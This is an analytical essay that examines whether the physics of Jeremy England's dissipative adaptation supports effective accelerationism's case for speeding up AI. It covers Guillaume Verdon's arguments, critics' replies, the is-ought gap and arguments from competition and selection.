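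In the same interview he gave the most careful version of the argument, which does not attribute a will to the universe and states its value judgement openly alongside the factual claim. He called the tendency towards growth "just a statistical statement about the future" and said that civilisation is "not on stiff rails". He also said the future is too chaotic for anyone to put a reliable probability on AI killing most people. He then summarised the "core thesis" of e/acc: adaptation driven by thermodynamics produced us, and "that process is good and we should keep it going".

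He justified the judgement by saying that life and consciousness are precious and that growth is the way to preserve them. A larger civilisation could also support more people, and he thinks the present generation has a responsibility to those future people. In 2025 he told The Atlas Society that a system becomes much less likely to die out completely as it grows. Suppose a settlement has a 1 in 100 chance of being wiped out in a given century. With three such settlements, the chance of losing all of them falls to 1 in a million, as long as the dangers are independent. An asteroid that hits the Earth would spare a colony on Mars, but a danger that can travel between planets might not. This argument for growth does not depend on dissipative adaptation being true.

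The careful version also includes a measure of progress. Verdon describes effective altruists as maximising "hedons", or units of pleasure, and objects that a person could score well by scrolling through videos for ever. He prefers to measure energy, because a joule is the same everywhere and hard to fake. He uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, a Type II as much as its star gives off, and a Type III as much as its galaxy gives off. Verdon told The Atlas Society that humanity is at "barely 1%" of Type I. The true figure is much lower, because people use about 20 terawatts, roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

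Some sympathisers accept the conclusion more readily than the physics. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), the futurist Giulio Prisco agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe. But he expects that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

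Verdon still makes the thermodynamic argument. In July 2025 he told The Atlas Society that a process like natural selection, which he named "thermodynamic selection", acts on all matter, and that the fitter systems are those that have dissipated more heat. This is step 2 of the original argument in Darwinian terms.

In April 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to a16z crypto's chapter list, they discuss thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation for about 21 minutes before reaching "The core disagreement".

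In the interview with Hsu, Verdon shifted his emphasis from heat to persistence. He argued that every system tries to persist, that it must become smarter to predict a more complex environment, and that it needs more free energy to do so. He treated pleasure and pain as unreliable signals of whether a person is likely to persist, and proposed measuring good by free-energy capture instead. He drew on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that living things survive by predicting their surroundings and avoiding surprises. Friston also uses the term free energy, but he means a measure of how badly a system predicts what it senses. Organisms keep that quantity low, whereas Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much physical free energy as it can.

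Verdon mentioned neither England nor dissipative adaptation in that interview, but said he was working with people from Friston's circle and hoped to set out his ideas in peer-reviewed papers. He was also less cautious than in 2023. He called progress "inevitable", tied it to the second law of thermodynamics, and said that people cannot stop it and can only "accelerate or die".

He also connected the argument to his company, Extropic. He said a civilisation's total intelligence is the power it uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. Climbing the Kardashev scale increases the power used, and Extropic's chips are meant to increase the intelligence per watt. He called total intelligence, defined this way, "the ultimate good", and acknowledged elsewhere in the interview that he is biased towards his own technology.

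### How much do supporters rely on the physics?

Prominent supporters mostly share the founders' policy of accelerating AI. In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova lists among them the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. She attributes the movement's appeal to frustration with years of criticism of the technology industry, opposition to AI safety, and a wish to see engineers as heroes. Her explanation does not include thermodynamics. In *Ep 76* of his podcast, the investor Joe Lonsdale likewise presents e/acc as a cultural counterforce to movements that spread distrust of technology, though he also considers it a cohesive framework.

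Andreessen has engaged with the physics more than most. He discussed the movement's thermodynamic roots on a podcast that his firm posted as *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025). Verdon told The Atlas Society that the two corresponded for months while Andreessen was writing his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. But Verdon described the manifesto as more practical and policy-focused than his own writing, and its case for growth rests largely on technology and markets.

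Elon Musk shares e/acc's goal of a civilisation that uses far more energy, and Verdon told Hsu that Musk's plans for solar-powered satellites were "e/acc gospel". But people can share that goal without accepting e/acc's position on regulation, and Verdon conceded in 2023 that Musk favoured regulating AI.

Vitalik Buterin (2023) shares much of e/acc's optimism but doesn't appeal to physics. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that people must choose the direction deliberately because maximising profit won't lead them to it. Verdon regards Buterin's version, d/acc, as a variant of e/acc that seeks a middle ground with AI safety.

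## Does the physics support the e/acc conclusion?

England derived his equation for a system that sits in a heat bath while an outside source does work on it. The founders of e/acc apply the equation to the whole universe, which has no surroundings to do work on it or absorb its heat. Their argument therefore has a problem in its physics, apart from any question of value.

### Nothing outside to push

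The expansion of the universe may supply a kind of heat bath. Because the expansion is speeding up, light setting out today from beyond a certain distance, called the cosmic event horizon, will never reach us. In theory, this horizon gives off a faint thermal glow at about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Dissipative adaptation also needs a drive, meaning an outside source of work, and physicists know of no such source for the universe as a whole. Stars run on free energy that the universe has had from its beginning. Without a drive there is no work to absorb, and the universe runs down towards equilibrium.

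Defenders can apply the argument to smaller systems. The Earth is driven by sunlight, and the dark sky, at 2.7 kelvin, serves as its heat bath. Most other parts of the universe would qualify too. This reply is sound, but it replaces the claim about what the universe favours with a separate claim about each system, and each system has its own energy barriers. Nobody has worked out these barriers for anything like a civilisation. In Nautilus' *The Physicist's New Book of Life* (2020), England said that he had not yet managed to apply his ideas rigorously even to living cells, in experiments or in theory.

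The retreat also fits badly with the growth the founders want. England's equation compares two outcomes under the same drive, but a civilisation that spreads to new stars changes its own energy supply. To compare futures with and without that spread, a physicist would have to draw a boundary around everything the civilisation might reach. If the boundary includes the stars, their light is no longer an outside drive. A defender could draw the boundary around all matter except the stars, which is odd but coherent. The question would then be whether life and intelligence absorb more starlight than lifeless matter would.

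### Trees, planets and black holes

When a tree grows on a plot of dark soil, its leaves turn at most a few per cent of the sunlight into sugar. The tree later burns most of that sugar, and fungi and bacteria break down the rest once the tree dies. Nearly all the sunlight ends up as heat, just as it would have on bare soil.

A tree absorbs more light than some soils, as a defender might point out, but less than others. A leafy tree reflects roughly 15 per cent of sunlight, wet black soil 10 per cent or less, and dry sand nearer 40 per cent. A tree would therefore raise absorption most on dry sand, where trees hardly grow, and lower it on wet black soil, where they grow well. Trees also cool themselves by evaporating water, so their heat leaves at a lower temperature and produces more entropy per joule, but if the leaves are 5 degrees cooler than the soil would have been, the gain is less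 than 2 per cent.

The choice of boundary matters as well. Sunlight passes straight through a box of air 100 metres above the plot, so anything opaque in that box would greatly increase the energy dissipated there, even though the ground below would otherwise have absorbed the same light. England's equation applies to both the plot and the box of air. A defender can fairly say that the hypothesis needs only some systems in which structure increases dissipation. Such systems are enough to show that a drive might sometimes help structure to form, but they don't support a forecast about civilisations, because whether structure increases dissipation depends on where the boundary is drawn.

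Absorbing light also does not distinguish living things from machines. Nautilus' *How Do You Say “Life” in Physics?* (2016) compares a tree with a solar panel, which also absorbs sunlight and gives off heat but is not alive.

The same difficulty arises with whole planets. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it intercepts about 98 per cent as much sunlight. Because it is darker, it absorbs somewhat more than the Earth does, yet it has no known life. Defenders can correctly reply that England's equation compares two outcomes for one planet, not two planets, and that Mercury lacks the water and mild temperatures that life needs. But this means that chemistry decides whether life arises on a planet, and biologists would have to study that chemistry with or without the equation.

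The founders' case is stronger in deep space. Most starlight never hits anything, so a swarm of solar collectors around a star would turn a lot of otherwise unabsorbed light into heat. But dust does this too. In the dustiest galaxies, it absorbs more than 90% of the starlight and re-emits the energy as infrared.

If the measure is entropy, living things can't compete with gravity. The entropy of a black hole is

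S = 4πGM²k / ħc

where M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For the mass of the Sun this comes to about 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k. Entropy grows with the square of the mass, so a black hole of 3 solar masses has 9 times as much, and two of them have 18 times as much. If they merge without losing mass, the new black hole has 6 solar masses and 36 times as much. The merger therefore adds 18 × 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k, or about 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ k. (Gravitational waves would carry off perhaps 5 per cent of the mass, which cuts the gain by about a fifth.)

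A civilisation that used all the light of its galaxy would have about 10³⁷ watts. If it shed the heat at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, kT would be 3.7 × 10⁻²³ joules and the civilisation would produce 2.7 × 10⁵⁹ k of entropy per second. Matching the one merger would take it 7 × 10¹⁸ seconds, or a little over 200 billion years, which is about 16 times the present age of the universe.

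The Earth would have far more entropy as a black hole than as a planet covered in life, but defenders can reply that the barrier to becoming one is enormous, so life might still be the best dissipator within reach. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that accessibility, which the founders' version of the argument leaves out, can outweigh dissipation. Defenders could also say that they care about energy put to use and not about entropy as such, but then they need a different premise, because the bias they describe is towards turning free energy into "more entropy". Even where England's hypothesis holds, energy capture need not keep growing, as his example of the shattered goblet shows.

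### Favoured and good

Even if the universe does favour larger and smarter civilisations, the founders' conclusion that people should help does not follow from that fact alone. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap, because a statement of fact does not by itself entail a statement of what anyone should do. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

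A reader's comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who says he could treat your mother's cancer but that this would be wrong, because the "will of the universe" is for her to die so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. He then spends the appointment explaining how soil breaks down a corpse. Everything he says about soil may be true, but it gives no reason to withhold treatment.

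The founders could answer that treating the patient serves growth better, since she can go on working and contributing. But decay and growth are both natural processes, so the doctor's appeal to physics is as sound as theirs. They prefer growth because they value it. People have often tried to prevent likely natural outcomes. For most of history, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and parents still tried to keep their children alive.

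In his more careful version, Verdon closes the gap by stating his value judgement openly. This makes the argument valid, but he then has to defend the judgement itself. He does so by appealing to the value of life and consciousness, so energy capture matters only when it serves them, which it doesn't always do. If the galaxy-wide civilisation diverted one of the two black holes to protect an inhabited planet, it would prevent more entropy than it produces in 200 billion years. That would be a catastrophe if the goal were to produce entropy, even though it would protect the life that Verdon says he values.

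Ranking civilisations by the power they use has a similar weakness. A town that heats its houses with the windows open uses more power than one that insulates them, but its residents are no better off. Power use may still be a fair rough guide to what a society can do, but it becomes a poor one if people treat using power as a goal in itself.

### Is resistance futile?

Another defence of the conclusion is that physics makes the outcome inevitable. Verdon came close to this in 2026 when he told Hsu that people cannot stop progress. But if the outcome is inevitable, it needs no help, and campaigns to slow AI down can do no harm. If people can avoid it, they need reasons to choose it or reject it. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane can still decide whether to open a parachute, so being subject to physical laws doesn't rule out such choices.

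A defender can try to escape this dilemma by arguing that intelligence will spread eventually, and that people control only when it spreads and who leads. That position is consistent, but it makes speed a choice, so the case for going faster has to rest on the benefits and dangers of doing so.

The scale of human energy use also counts against inevitability. At room temperature, humanity's 20 terawatts come to roughly 5 × 10³³ kT every second. If the odds between two futures grew exponentially with the energy dissipated, with nothing to offset it, a future with 1 per cent more power use would be favoured after one second by a factor of exp(5 × 10³¹). Regulators could not overcome such odds, and world energy use could never fall. But it fell by about 4 per cent in 2020, when governments closed workplaces and borders to contain a virus, so other causes can outweigh whatever advantage dissipation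 gives. The founders of e/acc also assume this when they campaign against heavy regulation.

### Minds, fires and paperclips

England's equation has no term for conscious experience. It gives the same odds to two machines that do the same things and absorb the same work, even if only one of them is conscious. The physics the founders cite therefore does not support their assurance that "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage.

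Proponents of e/acc could argue from biology instead. Consciousness presumably evolved because it was useful, and the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. This is their best argument, but it shows only that the brain's abilities helped animals enough to justify the energy used. Engineers might produce the same abilities without conscious experience, much as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

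A successor could also be conscious and still be bad for people. Greater intelligence has helped humans enormously but has often been disastrous for other species. Humans and their livestock now outweigh all wild mammals by more than ten to one.

The founders' argument would apply equally well to something with no purpose that anyone shares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Such a machine would satisfy every physical condition in the argument, because it would build power stations, copy itself, spread to other stars and give off vast amounts of heat. A spreading fire is a simpler example. England told Nautilus that it copies itself, on a loose enough definition of copying, although calling it alive would be contentious.

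### Competition without thermodynamics

E/acc's founders can drop England's theory and still argue that competition favours capable systems. Firms, states and machines that are better at getting resources grow faster and eventually make up most of what exists. This argument is much stronger than the one from dissipation because it requires only variety, some way for successful traits to carry over, and differences in growth. Darwin made the biological version without any theory of driven matter, and the argument would still hold if every claim about dissipative adaptation were false.

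However, selection favours whatever multiplies in the current conditions, which isn't always intelligence. Tapeworms descend from animals with guts but have lost their own, because they live inside a host that digests food for them. Plants make up about four-fifths of living matter by carbon, and animals less than one per cent. Defenders can fairly reply that humans use far more energy than their tiny share of living matter would suggest. That shows what intelligence can do once it has appeared, but not that selection generally produces it.

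People also set many of the conditions under which firms and technologies compete. Suppose that one AI company skips safety testing and grows by 5 per cent a year, while a rival that tests its products grows by 4 per cent. If they start at the same size, the careless company is about 60 per cent larger after 50 years. If a liability law cuts the careless company's growth to 3 per cent, the careful one ends up about 60 per cent larger. The companies compete in both cases, but the law determines which one grows faster. The selection argument therefore gives no general reason to leave AI unregulated. A defender can raise the serious objection that companies in countries without such a law will then pull ahead. Whether that calls for faster development or for an agreement between countries depends on what the rivals would do, which physics can't predict.

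### England on meaning

England looks outside physics for what his work means for human life. Dan Brown's 2017 thriller *Origin* includes a character called Jeremy England, whose theory a billionaire futurist uses to argue that science has made God irrelevant. The real England objected in a Wall Street Journal column, copied in full on a mailing list under the heading *Proofs of God?* (2017), writing that physics "can never address everything that needs to be said about human life". He gave the example that an equation can explain how an aeroplane stays up but can't convey the awe of flying above the clouds.

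England didn't mind that the novel mixed science with questions of meaning, but he disliked his fictional counterpart's lack of interest in such questions, which the character leaves to "the clerics and philosophers". England is an Orthodox rabbi, and he told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, that the novel prompted him to discuss both subjects in one book. He didn't want his ideas used to push in a direction he had no interest in, particularly by people who think that either science or the Bible must defeat the other. He compared science to a black-and-white camera pointed at a rainbow, which takes an accurate picture but leaves something out.

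England's book *Every Life Is on Fire* (2020) explains the physics through episodes from the Hebrew Bible, such as the signs that God gives Moses. A Publishers Weekly review called it "ambitious but disappointing". The chemist Peter Walhout was far warmer in *Book Reviews* (2022). He says England argues that readers must look beyond science to see why a living pile of molecules has more meaning than a pile of ashes.

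In *Why Physics Can't Tell Us What Life Is*, a Nautilus essay adapted from the book, England argues that people could tell living things from dead ones long before they had any physics, and that their idea of what it means to thrive is a judgement they did not learn from scientists. This bears directly on the word "utility", which the founders leave undefined. On his view, a physicist can measure how much energy a civilisation captures, but that measurement doesn't settle whether the civilisation is thriving.

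England also told Nautilus that describing a person as a collection of atoms should not replace describing them as "a moral being". He added that accounts of where we come from are never ideologically neutral, partly because they help some people gain power and persuade others to act. He made all these remarks before e/acc existed, so he was not judging the movement. But they show that the physicist who proposed dissipative adaptation draws his values from a different source, and that a person can accept the hypothesis without accepting Verdon's post-humanism.

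### Who benefits

The technology writer Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, argues that e/acc's talk of thermodynamics seems designed to win over technologists, who are inclined to trust "something that sounds scientific, even if it's nonsense". She finds it telling that Silicon Valley's philosophies so often suit people who are getting very rich. Becker (2025), in *More Everything Forever*, makes the broader charge that the tech industry's visions of space empires and limitless growth serve the power of a few billionaires.

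Verdon sells AI chips, investors in AI are among e/acc's best-known supporters, and a theory that makes their business the purpose of the universe is convenient for all of them. That is a good reason to check the theory carefully, but it isn't evidence that the theory is false. White makes much the same charge of self-interest against effective altruism, so if a convenient motive were enough to refute a position, her article would refute both effective altruism and e/acc.
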